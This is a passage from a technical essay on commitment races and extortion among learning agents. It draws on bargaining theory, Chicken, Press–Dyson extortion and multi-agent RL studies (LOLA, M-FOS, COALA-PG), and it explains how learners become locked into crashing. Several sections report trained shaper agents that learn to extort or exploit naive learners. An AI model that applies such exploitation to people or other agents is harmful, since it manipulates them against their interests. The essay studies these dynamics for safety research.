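Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007), in *Disagreement and Authority*, added a small fee for making a commitment. The fee removes the moderate commitments that would have prevented conflict. A negotiator who expects the other to insist on an even split gets half without committing, and so has no reason to pay the fee to insist on half. But if one negotiator stays uncommitted, the other has reason to demand everything. When commitments never fail, Ellingsen and Miettinen find that either one party gets the whole surplus or, in the only symmetric equilibrium, the two disagree with high probability.

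The size of the fee for committing matters a good deal. Suppose each negotiator either commits to taking the whole $10 or waits, and two who wait split it evenly. In the symmetric equilibrium, each waits with a probability equal to the fee in dollars divided by five, which makes the other indifferent between committing and waiting.

| Fee | Chance that each commits | Chance of disagreement | Expected payoff to each |
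|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 98% | 96% | $0.10 |
| $1.00 | 80% | 64% | $1.00 |
| $2.50 | 50% | 25% | $2.50 |

Both negotiators are better off when committing is expensive. At $5 or more neither has a reason to commit, and each gets $5.

In later work, Ellingsen and Miettinen let attempts to commit fail and found a single outcome, in which both sides try to commit and disagree with probability *q*². The $10 example gives the same result if negotiators try to commit to taking the whole amount. Against an opponent who does this, trying earns 5(1 − *q*²) before the fee and staying flexible earns 5(1 − *q*). The first is larger for every *q* between 0 and 1, so each side tries as long as the fee is small enough.

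If *q* is small, both sides may try to commit and still rarely collide. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur proves that as both players' power to commit shrinks towards zero, outcomes approach a version of the Nash bargaining solution that allows for unequal bargaining power.

People don't always use commitments as aggressively as these models predict. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of subjects divide €12, with one proposing a split and the other accepting or refusing. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing. In theory, responders who could commit in advance to a minimum should have demanded €10, but most demanded about half. When proposers could commit too, demands clustered more tightly around an equal split. In late rounds, pairs lost almost no money to disagreement in either version with commitments,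 but still lost a significant amount in the version without them. Chlaß and Miettinen think these results are best explained by reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity, which a learner trained only on its own payoff would lack.

### Choosing when to move

In these models, both sides commit at once. In Hamilton and Slutsky's (1990) commit-or-wait game, two firms instead choose when to commit. Each can either fix its output in the first period, without knowing whether the other is doing the same, or wait until the second period and respond to what the other did.

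If each firm in the market game described earlier can only wait or commit to the leader's output of 24.5 units, the firms earn these profits.

| | Firm 2 commits | Firm 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 commits** | 0, 0 | 300, 150 |
| **Firm 1 waits** | 150, 300 | 267, 267 |

This is another game of Chicken. A firm should commit only if it thinks its rival has less than a 2/11 chance of committing, or about 18 percent. Both firms commit only if each badly underestimates the chance that the other will.

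van Damme and Hurkens (1996), in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*, asked which firm would dare to commit if one had lower production costs. They used risk dominance, a criterion that selects the equilibrium that is safer to play when neither side knows what the other expects. Suppose firm 1's cost per unit is 4 higher than in the table, while firm 2's is unchanged. By their formulas, firm 1 gains 23 by leading instead of moving simultaneously, and firm 2 gains 39. If both commit, firm 1 loses 41 and firm 2 still makes 53. Firm 1 should then commit only if it puts the chance that firm 2 commits below 16 percent, while firm 2 can tolerate up to 21 percent. They prove that the low-cost firm leads in the full game too, where firms can commit to any output.

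When firms compete on price with similar but not identical products, each would rather follow than lead, so that it can see the other's price and set its own a little lower. They therefore compete over who can wait longer. Van Damme and Hurkens (2004), in *Endogenous Price Leadership*, find that the low-cost firm would also prefer to follow, but that it leads here as well because waiting is riskier for it.

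Both firms do rush in another of Hamilton and Slutsky's games, where they first announce when they will produce and then choose their outputs knowing the order. In the market game, producing early is better whatever the rival does. A firm that produces early earns 300 instead of 267 if its rival produces late, and 267 instead of 150 if its rival produces early. Both therefore produce early and earn 267, just as they would with no choice of timing. The rush does no harm because neither firm fixes its output before knowing the order. Even so, Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2005), in *Endogenous timing in duopoly*, found that a substantial share of laboratory subjects chose the later period.

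Players may also commit early because they fear what will happen later, even if neither wants to lead. van Damme and Hurkens (1993), in *Commitment Robust Equilibria and Endogenous Timing*, describe a game in which two players get 2 each if both choose one action, 1 each if both choose another, and nothing if they choose differently. If they expect to miscoordinate in the second period, and each expects the other to commit to the worse action in the first, both may do so and get 1 each instead of 2.

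The same paper proves that, in almost all games, an equilibrium in which players randomise can't remain an equilibrium in the commit-or-wait game if either player would gain by moving first. In Chicken, the mixed equilibrium gives a player −0.01, while moving first gives +1. The peaceful M-FOS pairs had scores that matched this mixed equilibrium, but the agents couldn't choose when to fix an action. If they could, one of the two would have a reason to depart from it.

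In *To commit or not to commit*, Huck, Müller and Normann tested the commit-or-wait game with human players. Leader–follower outcomes were extremely rare, while the outputs of the ordinary simultaneous game were common. Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game*, account for this with players who reason to different depths and expect their opponents to be a mixture of shallower reasoners. In their model, a firm that commits first may choose an output above that of the simultaneous game but below the full leader's output. A shaper, by contrast, treats every opponent as exactly one order below itself.

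The race to be first may disappear if players become committed gradually. In Caruana and Einav's *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*, players announce their intended actions and can change them as often as they like before a deadline, but a change lowers their payoff more the later they make it. With two players and two actions, there is almost always a single equilibrium, and it doesn't depend on who announces first.

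Suppose that in Chicken, player 1 loses only 50 in a crash. Once the penalty for changing one's mind exceeds 49, player 1 will no longer swerve to avoid a crash, while player 2 will still do so until the penalty reaches 99. Player 2 anticipates this and swerves from the start, so the player with less to lose wins. But this result requires both players to see each other's announcements and reason backwards from the deadline, and a shaper that looks one step ahead does neither.

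### A reputation for going straight

A player that isn't bound to an action may still gain by acting as if it were. Fudenberg and Levine (1989) studied a patient player who meets a long series of opponents, each of whom plays once and knows the history. The opponents believe there is a small chance that the player is a stubborn type that always takes the leader's action. Fudenberg and Levine proved that the patient player can then secure nearly the leader's payoff.

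The proof works by counting how often opponents are surprised. In Chicken with a crash payoff of −100, an opponent goes straight only if it thinks the patient player has at most a 1 percent chance of going straight. If the player goes straight anyway, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability that opponents assign to the stubborn type by at least 100. If that probability starts at one in a thousand, one crash raises it to at least 10 percent, and every later opponent swerves. Compared with always swerving, the player makes up the loss from the crash in fifty rounds.

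Reputations form more slowly when crashes are mild. In the tournament version of Chicken used by Lee and colleagues, an opponent goes straight unless it thinks the other side is at least 50 percent likely to do so. Each crash may then only double the belief, so the player may need nine crashes to build the same reputation.

Opponents have to be unsure whom they face. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) examines a game in which the follower sees the leader's single move with a little noise. If the follower already knows what the leader will do in equilibrium, it dismisses any surprising observation as noise. The leader then gains nothing by choosing a move meant to influence the follower, and it loses the advantage of moving first, at least when neither player randomises. If the leader might be a stubborn type, a surprising observation is informative, so the follower can't dismiss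 it.

### Two players who might both be stubborn

When both players are long-lived and each might be stubborn, each has a reason to hold out and wait for the other to give in. Economists call this a war of attrition. Abreu and Gul (2000) solved it in *Bargaining and Reputation* for two players dividing a sum of 1. A stubborn player always demands the same share and never accepts less. A flexible player can pretend to be stubborn, but reveals that it is flexible as soon as it concedes.

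Suppose that both players demand 0.6 and both discount the future at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time. Whoever concedes gets the remaining 0.4. By waiting for a short time *dt*, a player delays that 0.4, which costs it 0.1 × 0.4 × *dt*. If the opponent concedes at rate λ, there is a chance λ *dt* that it does so in the meantime, and the player then gets 0.6, a gain of 0.2. A player who might concede at any moment must be indifferent between conceding and waiting, so

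0.2λ = 0.04, and λ = 0.2

In general, if player *i* demands αᵢ and player *j* discounts at rate *r*ⱼ, player *i* concedes at the rate

λᵢ = *r*ⱼ(1 − αᵢ) / (αᵢ + αⱼ − 1)

Each player's concession rate keeps the other indifferent, which is why it depends on the other's impatience.

Now suppose that player 1 is stubborn with probability 0.1 and player 2 with probability 0.01. Stubborn types never concede, so the longer a player holds out, the more likely it is to be stubborn. At a concession rate of 0.2, this probability grows by a factor of e^(0.2*t*) by time *t*. Player 1's probability would reach 1 at time 11.5 and player 2's at 23.0.

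In equilibrium, both players must become certain to be stubborn at the same time. If player 1 became certain to be stubborn first, a flexible player 2 would give in immediately. A flexible player 1 would foresee this and stop conceding shortly beforehand, so player 2 would no longer be indifferent between waiting and giving in.

Player 2 therefore concedes at the very start with probability 0.9. In the remaining tenth of cases it is stubborn with probability 0.01/0.1, or 0.1, and the two players are level. (The 0.9 counts stubborn types. A flexible player 2 concedes at the start with probability 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91.)

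A flexible player 1 then expects 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.58, and a flexible player 2 expects 0.4. If both had been stubborn with probability 0.1, neither would concede at the start. Each would expect 0.4, so together they would expect a fifth less than the full sum.

Patience can make up for a weak reputation. Halving player 2's discount rate to 0.05 would exactly offset its tenfold disadvantage in credibility, because player 1's concession rate would drop to 0.1 and both would reach certainty at time 23.0. Abreu and Gul prove that delay disappears as stubborn types become very rare. In that limit, if there are enough kinds of stubborn type, the players' shares are inversely proportional to their discount rates.

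Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested this model in the laboratory by adding stubborn types to the pool of bargainers. Human subjects imitated these types, as the theory predicts.

### What learners have instead of types

A frozen policy is the clearest example of a stubborn type among learners, and a policy with a very low learning rate comes close. A LOLA learner with a high look-ahead rate can also behave like a stubborn type, although the algorithm doesn't deliberately imitate one or model whether others see it as stubborn.

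Most of the learners discussed so far respond to an opponent's stubbornness without inferring that the opponent is stubborn. A naive learner reacts only to its opponent's present behaviour and doesn't estimate whether the opponent will keep holding out. Its concession rate also isn't set at the level that would make the opponent indifferent between conceding and holding out. This makes a naive learner easier to lead than the players in the theorems. For instance, it can't dismiss a surprising observation as noise, because it has no expectation to compare it with.

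LOLA in effect expects a naive opponent with certainty and never revises that expectation, even though its opponent's first step forward would show that it is wrong. Suppose a learner instead assigned probability *w* to facing a naive opponent and 1 − *w* to facing a LOLA learner. When both players go straight half the time and the look-ahead rate is 0.01, the slopes found earlier are +51 against a naive opponent and −49 against a LOLA learner. Their weighted average is 100*w* − 49, so the learner would push only if *w* were above 0.49.

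Agents that remember past play come closer to real inference, and their training partners play the role of a prior belief. M-FOS swerved after training against LOLA, an opponent that doesn't yield. The shapers in the 2026 tournament had trained only against naive learners, which give way sooner or later. In Bayesian terms, their prior probability of meeting a stubborn opponent was close to zero, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of exactly zero, however many crashes follow. This is an analogy, because nobody has shown that these agents represent beliefs about opponents. But it fits the finding that DUOS learned to give way to M-FOS after training on Chicken and not after training on the prisoner's dilemma alone.

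Learning agents also face a counterpart to the fee for committing. An agent that stops adapting to one opponent may do worse against others, so an agent that meets many kinds of opponent loses more by committing. By the logic of Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, this larger loss should make collisions less common.

### Telling delay from collision

Two shapers in Chicken could produce a one-sided concession, a drawn-out standoff or a collision that neither can end. Bargaining theory predicts a quick concession if one side is visibly more credible, more patient or less hurt by a crash. It predicts a standoff of unpredictable length if the agents are well matched and each can give way but thinks the other might not. A lasting collision requires commitments that neither side can take back, or agents that never learn from crashing.

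Average scores can help separate the last two cases. In a war of attrition, a flexible player never expects less than it would get by conceding at once, because it can always concede. Suppose two players repeat Chicken and discount the future by 0.1 percent per round. Holding out for a round loses a player 99 more points than swerving, and winning is worth about 2,000 points more than losing. Each player therefore concedes with a probability of about 5 percent per round. They crash for about ten rounds on average, and each expects about −1,000 points in total, the same as if it had swerved from the start, because the expected losses from crashing offset the expected gain from winning.

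With the tournament's milder payoffs, a player loses only 1 per round by holding out and gains about 3,000 by winning. Each player would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of conceding in any round, and the standoff would last about 1,500 rounds on average. Each tournament run had only 1,000 rounds, so constant crashing would not by itself rule out a rational standoff.

Most of the scores count against a war of attrition. In all six pairings among the four shapers, both sides averaged 0.51 or less, when giving way would have scored about 1. LOLA pairs in the harsher game averaged −85.96, when swerving every time would have scored at least −1. Both results look like collisions between agents that didn't learn from crashing. The M-FOS agents that trained against each other averaged −0.01, which is consistent with either a well-judged contest or no contest at all. Payoffs per round would help distinguish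 the two, since a war of attrition should begin with a run of crashes and end with one side giving way for good.

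## How mutual extortion can turn into cooperation

LOLA pairs crash in Chicken because each agent keeps pushing for the leader's payoff and neither learns from its losses. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, researchers have trained agents that exploit weaker learners just as hard but still end up cooperating with each other. This is the best evidence so far that a contest between shapers can de-escalate on its own. The contest begins with a form of exploitation called extortion.

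### How extortion works

Press and Dyson (2012) described extortion in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. In their version of the game, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An extortioner cooperates with a probability that depends only on what happened in the previous round. The table gives the probabilities from their numerical example. "Surplus" means a player's payoff in the previous round minus 1, the payoff for mutual defection.

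| Previous round | Extortioner's surplus | Opponent's surplus | Extortioner's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 | 4 | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers follow a simple rule. Count the extortioner's chance of cooperating as 1 in a round where it cooperated and 0 in a round where it defected. From each round to the next, that chance changes by 1/26 of the extortioner's surplus minus three times the opponent's. After mutual cooperation, for example, it changes by (2 − 6)/26 and drops from 1 to 11/13. Over a long game, the rises and falls must cancel out, because a probability can't keep moving in one direction. The extortioner's average surplus is therefore exactly three times the opponent's, whatever the opponent does. (This version of the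 proof comes from Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. Press and Dyson used determinants.)

The 3 here is the extortion factor, and an extortioner can choose any factor above 1. With a factor of 1, the same family of strategies includes tit-for-tat. Press and Dyson also prove that an opponent gains nothing by remembering more than one round.

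An opponent can increase its own surplus only by increasing the extortioner's by three times as much. Both do best when the opponent always cooperates. The extortioner then defects in four rounds out of eleven and averages 3.73, while the opponent averages 1.91, which is still more than the 1 it would get by always defecting.

A naive learner can learn this reply even if it starts by defecting every time. Suppose it cooperates once and then goes back to defecting. Cooperating lowers its payoff by 1, but the extortioner may respond by cooperating for a round or more, which raises the learner's payoff by 2.15 on average. Press and Dyson ran many simulations of learners that changed their strategies in small steps to increase their own payoffs, and every learner ended up giving the extortioner its maximum payoff. They did not prove that this always happens.

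A higher extortion factor raises the extortioner's payoff, up to a limit of 4.33, but pushes the opponent's payoff down towards 1. The opponent then has almost no reason to cooperate, so an extortioner in this game always has to offer the opponent something.

Extortion also depends on commitment. Press and Dyson point out that an opponent who realises that the extortioner could change its strategy is playing an ultimatum game. If the opponent always defects, it loses 0.91 per round and the extortioner loses 2.73, which might persuade the extortioner to settle for less. But if the extortioner has fixed its strategy, defecting can't get the opponent a better deal.

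People sometimes refuse to give in to extortion. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) describes an earlier laboratory experiment in which people cooperated with extortionate strategies only half as often as with generous ones, so generosity earned more. The paper itself reports the opposite result and suggests that subjects in the earlier experiment may have had too little chance to learn.

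### When two extortioners meet

If each of two players insists on three times the other's surplus, both must have a surplus of zero. They defect forever and earn 1 each.

Either player can improve on this by softening, even if the other doesn't. Suppose that two extortioners with the probabilities above have settled into mutual defection, and one of them cooperates once. That player gains 3.25 points on average before the pair falls back into mutual defection, and the other gains three times as much, 9.75 points.

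The prisoner's dilemma starts to look like Chicken if the only choices are to extort or to cooperate unconditionally. An extortioner facing a cooperator gets 3.73 and the cooperator gets 1.91, while two cooperators get 3 each and two extortioners get 1 each. Each player therefore wants to extort if the other cooperates and to cooperate if the other extorts. Hilbe and colleagues found that extortioners and unconditional cooperators can coexist stably in one population, as hard and soft players do in Chicken.

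Tit-for-tat does no worse against extortioners than another extortioner would, and it earns 3 against another tit-for-tat player. A player can therefore resist extortion and still benefit from cooperating with similar players.

Hilbe and colleagues found that extortion didn't last in large simulated populations but could help cooperation spread. A population of pure defectors can keep defecting for a long time. Extortioners can drift into it because they earn the same as defectors there, and they then give way to a more cooperative strategy that repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. Extortioners did well only in very small populations (roughly ten or fewer), where beating rivals matters more than earning a lot.

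*From extortion to generosity* (2013) likewise finds that natural selection replaces extortioners with "generous" strategies. These use the same kind of rule, but their baseline is the payoff for mutual cooperation instead of mutual defection, so a generous player loses more than its opponent when payoffs fall below that baseline. Two generous players end up cooperating fully, while two extortioners end up in full defection.

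### M-FOS as extortioner and cooperator

M-FOS, the trial-and-error shaper, learned to extort its opponents without anyone programming it to. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Lu and colleagues used, mutual cooperation earns each player −1 and mutual defection −2. M-FOS and its opponents averaged the following payoffs.

| Opponent | M-FOS's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
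| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-MAML | −0.67 | −1.86 |
| M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The naive learner did worse than if it had always defected, which a fixed extortion strategy could never cause. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between something like extortion and outright defection. The learner adjusted too slowly to protect itself. Lu and colleagues also tried an opponent that could see M-FOS's next policy and immediately play a best reply. Against this opponent, M-FOS settled on a strategy close to Press and Dyson's and averaged −0.71.

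The result against LOLA depended on how the researchers trained M-FOS. When they used a genetic algorithm, M-FOS learned to exploit LOLA and scored −0.73. When they used reinforcement learning instead, M-FOS and LOLA cooperated, scoring −1.03 and −1.02.

Two M-FOS agents that had each learned to exploit naive learners cooperated almost perfectly with each other, using policies close to tit-for-tat. Lu and colleagues had gradually switched from naive opponents to self-play, but they didn't explain why this should turn exploitation into cooperation.

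### Why a mixed population cooperates

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Multi-Agent Cooperation through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients*. They first trained agents with simple policies, each made up of five cooperation probabilities. In the game these agents played, mutual cooperation earns each player 1, mutual defection earns each 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the other player gets −1.

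A shaper that trained against naive learners became an extortioner, even if it started out always defecting. Its policy closely matched the family of extortionate strategies that Press and Dyson described. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, both became cooperative. Shapers that trained with naive learners and other shapers at the same time reliably learned to cooperate with each other, but a group of only shapers kept defecting.

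The naive learners give the shapers a reason to stop defecting. A shaper that rewards a naive learner for cooperating can observe it cooperating more in response, so always defecting is no longer a best reply to the group. Playing against other shapers then makes the agents less extortionate, because an extortioner's best reply to another extortioner is to cooperate more. In a group without naive learners, no agent can observe another one learning, so none learns that rewarding cooperation works.

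The training method also helps explain the second step. A shaper takes account of how a naive learner will change, but when it faces another shaper, it only follows the slope of its own payoff against the other's current policy, as a naive learner would. Two shapers soften because neither has committed itself to extortion and neither expects the other to give way.

Meulemans and colleagues then built a more practical method, COALA-PG, which doesn't require access to the other agents' parameters or learning rules. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, a naive learner played sixteen games in parallel and updated its policy after every ten rounds. A shaper's move in one game had only a small effect on the next update, but that update changed the learner's behaviour in all sixteen. COALA-PG weighs these later effects correctly against the immediate reward. M-FOS's reinforcement learning rule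 gives the immediate reward sixteen times too much weight in this setting, so the benefit of shaping has too little influence on what the shaper learns.

When three quarters of their opponents were naive learners, COALA-PG agents extorted the naive learners and cooperated with each other. They had to work out from play which kind of opponent they faced. Agents that used the same neural network but M-FOS's learning rule ended up defecting. This doesn't contradict the M-FOS self-play result, which used simpler policies and exact payoffs. When Meulemans and colleagues trained a COALA-PG agent with an M-FOS agent, each averaged about 0.85, close to the 1 they would get from full cooperation.

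### Why LOLA cooperates

The same explanation applies to pairs of LOLA learners, which cooperate without any naive learners present. A LOLA learner models its opponent as a naive learner that starts from the real opponent's current policy. If LOLA looks only one or two steps ahead, this simulated opponent still plays much like the real one, which is also trying to extort. LOLA therefore learns partly how to influence a naive learner and partly how to respond to an extortioner.

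If LOLA looks many steps ahead, it calculates its payoff against an imaginary opponent that has already changed a great deal, so it learns to extort an opponent that doesn't exist. Meulemans and colleagues tested look-aheads of up to 20 steps and found that pairs with a short look-ahead cooperated while pairs with a long one earned little. When the researchers froze a policy from one of the low-scoring pairs and trained a new naive learner against it, the policy extorted that learner, so these pairs hadn't returned to plain defection.

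Adding some of the ordinary payoff slope to LOLA's update, which makes each learner respond to its actual opponent, raised the scores of pairs with long look-aheads. The pattern also fits the results in Chicken, where a very large look-ahead rate seems to make exact LOLA more likely to crash when it plays itself. In both games, looking further ahead makes a LOLA learner act more like a leader, which becomes a problem when the other learner does the same.

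### Agents that lead and follow at once

Naive learners in these experiments adapt by changing their parameters, but a neural network can also adapt with its parameters fixed. If it receives the history of a game as input, it can learn during training to recognise an opponent's strategy and respond to it within the same game. Researchers call this in-context learning, and today's large language models do it too.

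Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used this ability in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents were small neural networks that played the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds at a time. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies, each with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. The researchers didn't tell the agents which kind of opponent they faced, and didn't divide the agents into naive learners and shapers.

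The agents learned to cooperate. Weis and colleagues repeated the training with ten random seeds and two learning methods. One was A2C, a standard form of reinforcement learning. The other, which they call predictive policy improvement, trains a network to predict how a game will continue, then uses simulated continuations to choose better actions.

They also trained agents in separate stages to see how cooperation arises.

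First, an agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to identify each opponent during a game and move towards the best reply. The researchers then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, which still adapted during each game and would cooperate more if that seemed to increase its reward. With predictive policy improvement, the extortioner's average reward was about 0.9, more than its victim's but less than the 1 it would have got from mutual cooperation. With A2C, the extortioner's average was about 1.25.

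When two extortioners were trained against each other, each agent's attempts to extort made the other more cooperative during a game, and training reinforced this change from one game to the next. The same sequence appeared partway through the main experiment, where agents tried to extort each other at the start of a game and cooperated more later. The A2C extortioners were less stable. They moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later returned to mutual defection.

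Each agent in this experiment is therefore a follower within a game and something like a leader over the course of training. Both roles seem to matter. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies, the agents ended up defecting. They also defected when they were told at the start of each game about their opponent (its exact probabilities if it played a fixed strategy, or that it was another learner). An agent that knows what it is facing has less need to adapt during the game, so its opponent has less chance to influence it by rewarding cooperation.

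In Kokotajlo's argument, an agent's tendency to adapt is a weakness that others will exploit. These agents do exploit it, but because both adapt, each can make the other more cooperative. Knowing more about an opponent is a handicap in both cases, in Kokotajlo's account because it makes an agent yield, and here because it removes the need to respond.

### Whether the same thing would happen in Chicken

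Both studies rely heavily on the prisoner's dilemma, where both players can soften and both benefit. In a single round of Chicken, however, each player wants the other to be the one that softens.

Repeated Chicken leaves more room for compromise, because players can reward and punish each other. Roemheld (2013), in *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief*, showed that extortion strategies also exist in Chicken, and *Zero-determinant strategies in iterated multi-strategy games* (2014) covered Chicken with a more general method. Roemheld measures surplus in Chicken from the payoff for swerving, because a player can always guarantee itself at least that much. The next table applies an extortion factor of 3 to Press and Dyson's prisoner's dilemma and to Chicken with a crash payoff of −100. "Giving way" means always cooperating in the first game and always swerving in the second.

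| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| An extortioner and a player who gives way | 3.73 and 1.91 | 0.5 and −0.5 |
| Two extortioners | 1 each | −1 each |
| Two players who give way | 3 each | 0 each |

The payoffs have the same order in both games. Two extortioners in Chicken would crash in one round in a hundred, and either could gain half a point per round by giving way. If shapers in Chicken learned this kind of extortion, they might then become less extortionate, as they do in the prisoner's dilemma.

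But a shaper in Chicken has no reason to learn extortion. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to a player who always defects is to defect, so a learner that adapts punishes a greedy opponent, and a shaper has to offer some cooperation to get any back. In Chicken, the best reply to a player who always goes straight is to swerve. A learner that adapts rewards a greedy opponent, so a shaper can get the full +1 by always going straight, twice what it would earn from extortion with a factor of 3. The adaptation that leads the agents of Weis and colleagues to cooperate could therefore lead a learner in Chicken to give in.

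The effect of a mixed population would also depend heavily on who is in it. Suppose a shaper can't tell its opponents apart and must either always stand firm or always give way. Naive learners yield to a firm player, but other firm shapers don't. The threshold given earlier, the gain from leading divided by the arrogance penalty, is three quarters in the mild Chicken of the 2026 tournament, so the shaper should stand firm there as long as fewer than three quarters of its opponents do. In a group where three quarters are naive, as in the COALA-PG experiment, every shaper would then stand firm and crash whenever it met another shaper. With a crash payoff of −100, the threshold is about 2 percent, so shapers in the same group would have good reason not to all stand firm.

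Agents would learn something different from playing random fixed strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, Weis and colleagues' agents learned to defect against most of them and to cooperate with those that behaved like tit-for-tat. In Chicken with a crash payoff of −100, always going straight would earn more than always swerving against fewer than one in a hundred such strategies, since most would go straight too often. Agents trained in a population with many of them would therefore learn to swerve, at least until they had good evidence that their opponent would. A shaper that can recognise its opponent from play could do better than one with a single policy for everyone, but it might have to crash a few times before it recognised its opponent.

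Chicken also gives players more room to escalate. In the prisoner's dilemma, no player can push another below the payoff for mutual defection, so an extortioner can't threaten anything worse. In Chicken, a crash is much worse than swerving, and an extortioner can measure its surplus from a baseline below the swerving payoff. Roemheld notes that when two extortioners use different baselines, the one with the lower baseline earns more. For example, if both use a factor of 2 and their baselines are −1 and −2, they average −1.67 and −1.33 respectively. Both do worse than if both had used −1. If the first player then gives in and always swerves, the second earns 0.67 per round instead of the 0.33 it would have earned with a baseline of −1. Players might therefore compete over who can tolerate the worst outcome, as they do in a commitment race.

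### What researchers have tested so far

Weis and colleagues tested only the prisoner's dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues also tested CleanUp-lite, a two-player game in which agents collect apples that grow only when a nearby river is clean enough. Agents can clean the river, pick apples or temporarily freeze each other. The game is a little like Chicken, because each agent would prefer the other to clean but both suffer if neither does. COALA-PG agents got naive learners to clean more than their share. When COALA-PG agents played each other, they divided the work more evenly and froze each other less often than agents trained with earlier methods did.

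This result is encouraging, but cleaning is easier to share than right of way. An agent can do part of the cleaning and still get some of the apples. The study doesn't show what would happen if only one agent could get the outcome it wanted.

The closest test in Chicken itself is Lu and colleagues' match between two M-FOS agents, which almost never crashed. The agents therefore softened in some way, but we can't tell from their average payoff of about 0 how they divided the gains. They might have treated each other equally, or each might have won half the runs.

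*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) tested learners that weren't shapers in Battle of the Sexes, and some settled for their opponent's preferred outcome. One type gave up most of the available reward but kept a little by mixing its two actions in a ratio of nine to one. The results don't show whether two shapers would both soften, but they do illustrate that avoiding conflict in such a game can leave one side with the worse deal.

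No experiment seems to have tested the full training recipe, which mixes other shapers with naive learners or varied fixed strategies, in a game where the two sides prefer different equilibria.

### The mark that the prisoner's dilemma lacks

The iterated prisoner's dilemma has the first mark of a commitment race, because an extortioner earns more than its victim and more than a naive learner earns against another. It can also have the second, because an agent can fix an extortion strategy and let its opponent discover it through play. It's unclear whether it has the third. An agent does better as the extortioner than as the victim, which could encourage it to commit first, but agents in the experiments had plenty of time to train and couldn't choose when to commit.

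The fourth mark of a commitment race is missing from Press and Dyson's game. Two committed extortioners earn 1 each, which is what two naive learners get by defecting. They miss out on the 3 each that cooperation would bring, but they're no worse off than if neither had tried to shape the other. Even an extortioner's victim gets 1.91. In Chicken, by contrast, a player that yields to the other's commitment does worse than naive learners do on average, and a player does far worse if both stand firm.

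A game without the fourth mark can still have a lasting winner. Hilbe and colleagues simulated two species playing the prisoner's dilemma with each other, such as a host and the microbes that live inside it. When both evolved at about the same speed, neither extorted the other. When the microbes evolved faster, they did better at first, but the hosts eventually evolved to extort them and took more than 90 percent of the surplus. The hosts had to adapt slowly for this to last. Once the microbes were cooperating, a host that adapted quickly would have switched to plain defection, leaving the microbes no reason to cooperate. Mutual softening therefore depends on both sides continuing to adapt at a similar pace.

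## How learners get locked in, and what lets them back out

Ordinary features of training can slow or stop a learner's adaptation, locking it into a strategy without anyone deciding to commit it. This is serious in Chicken, because two learners that both go straight will keep crashing unless at least one learns to swerve.

### Commitment without a decision

Developers often lower the learning rate during training so that the policy settles down. Suppose a learner directly adjusts its probability of going straight, has reached certainty, and faces an opponent that also always goes straight. Its slope is −99. If the learning rate halves after every update, all future updates together can change the probability by at most 2 × 99 times the current rate. Once the rate is below about 0.005, the learner can never fully return to swerving, however often it crashes. If the rate is instead 0.01/*t*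 at update *t*, it falls slowly enough that the learner can always return, but returning takes longer the more updates the learner has already had. It needs about 1.75 times that number again, so after 1,000 updates it would need roughly 1,750 more.

Freezing a policy at deployment stops its updates. Levi and colleagues intend some of their methods for learners that train against a simulated opponent and are then deployed with fixed parameters. If two developers do this separately, each with a simulated opponent that gives way, both agents will be committed to going straight, although nobody chose to commit them. But an agent with fixed parameters can still adapt within a game, as those of Weis and colleagues did, and a developer can retrain an agent that keeps crashing. Freezing is a full commitment only if the policy ignores what the opponent does and the developer can't step in quickly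 enough.

A learner that stores its policy as log-odds can also get stuck while its learning rate is high. At log-odds of 7, it goes straight with probability 0.999. A small change in log-odds then changes the probability by only about 0.0009 times as much, and the learner's gradient shrinks by the same factor. Against an opponent equally likely to go straight, the slope of −99 becomes −0.09. With a learning rate of 1, one update lowers the log-odds only from 7 to 6.91, so even a near-certain crash barely changes the policy, an effect called saturation. The table shows how many updates two naive learners with a learning rate of 1 need to back off if both start at the same log-odds.

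| Starting log-odds | Chance of going straight | Factor applied to the slope | Updates needed to back off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 4 |
| 7 | 0.9991 | 0.0009 | 14 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | about 225 |
| 12 | 0.999994 | 0.000006 | about 1,650 |

Lu and colleagues ran 100 updates, so a naive pair that started above log-odds of about 9.2 would crash for the whole run. At their learning rate of 1, the straight-line version of LOLA jumps from even odds to log-odds of 67 in one update. Most machine learning software uses single-precision numbers, which round the probability to exactly 1 once the log-odds pass about 17. The usual formula for the gradient then gives exactly zero, and LOLA's shaping terms also vanish because they contain the same factor.

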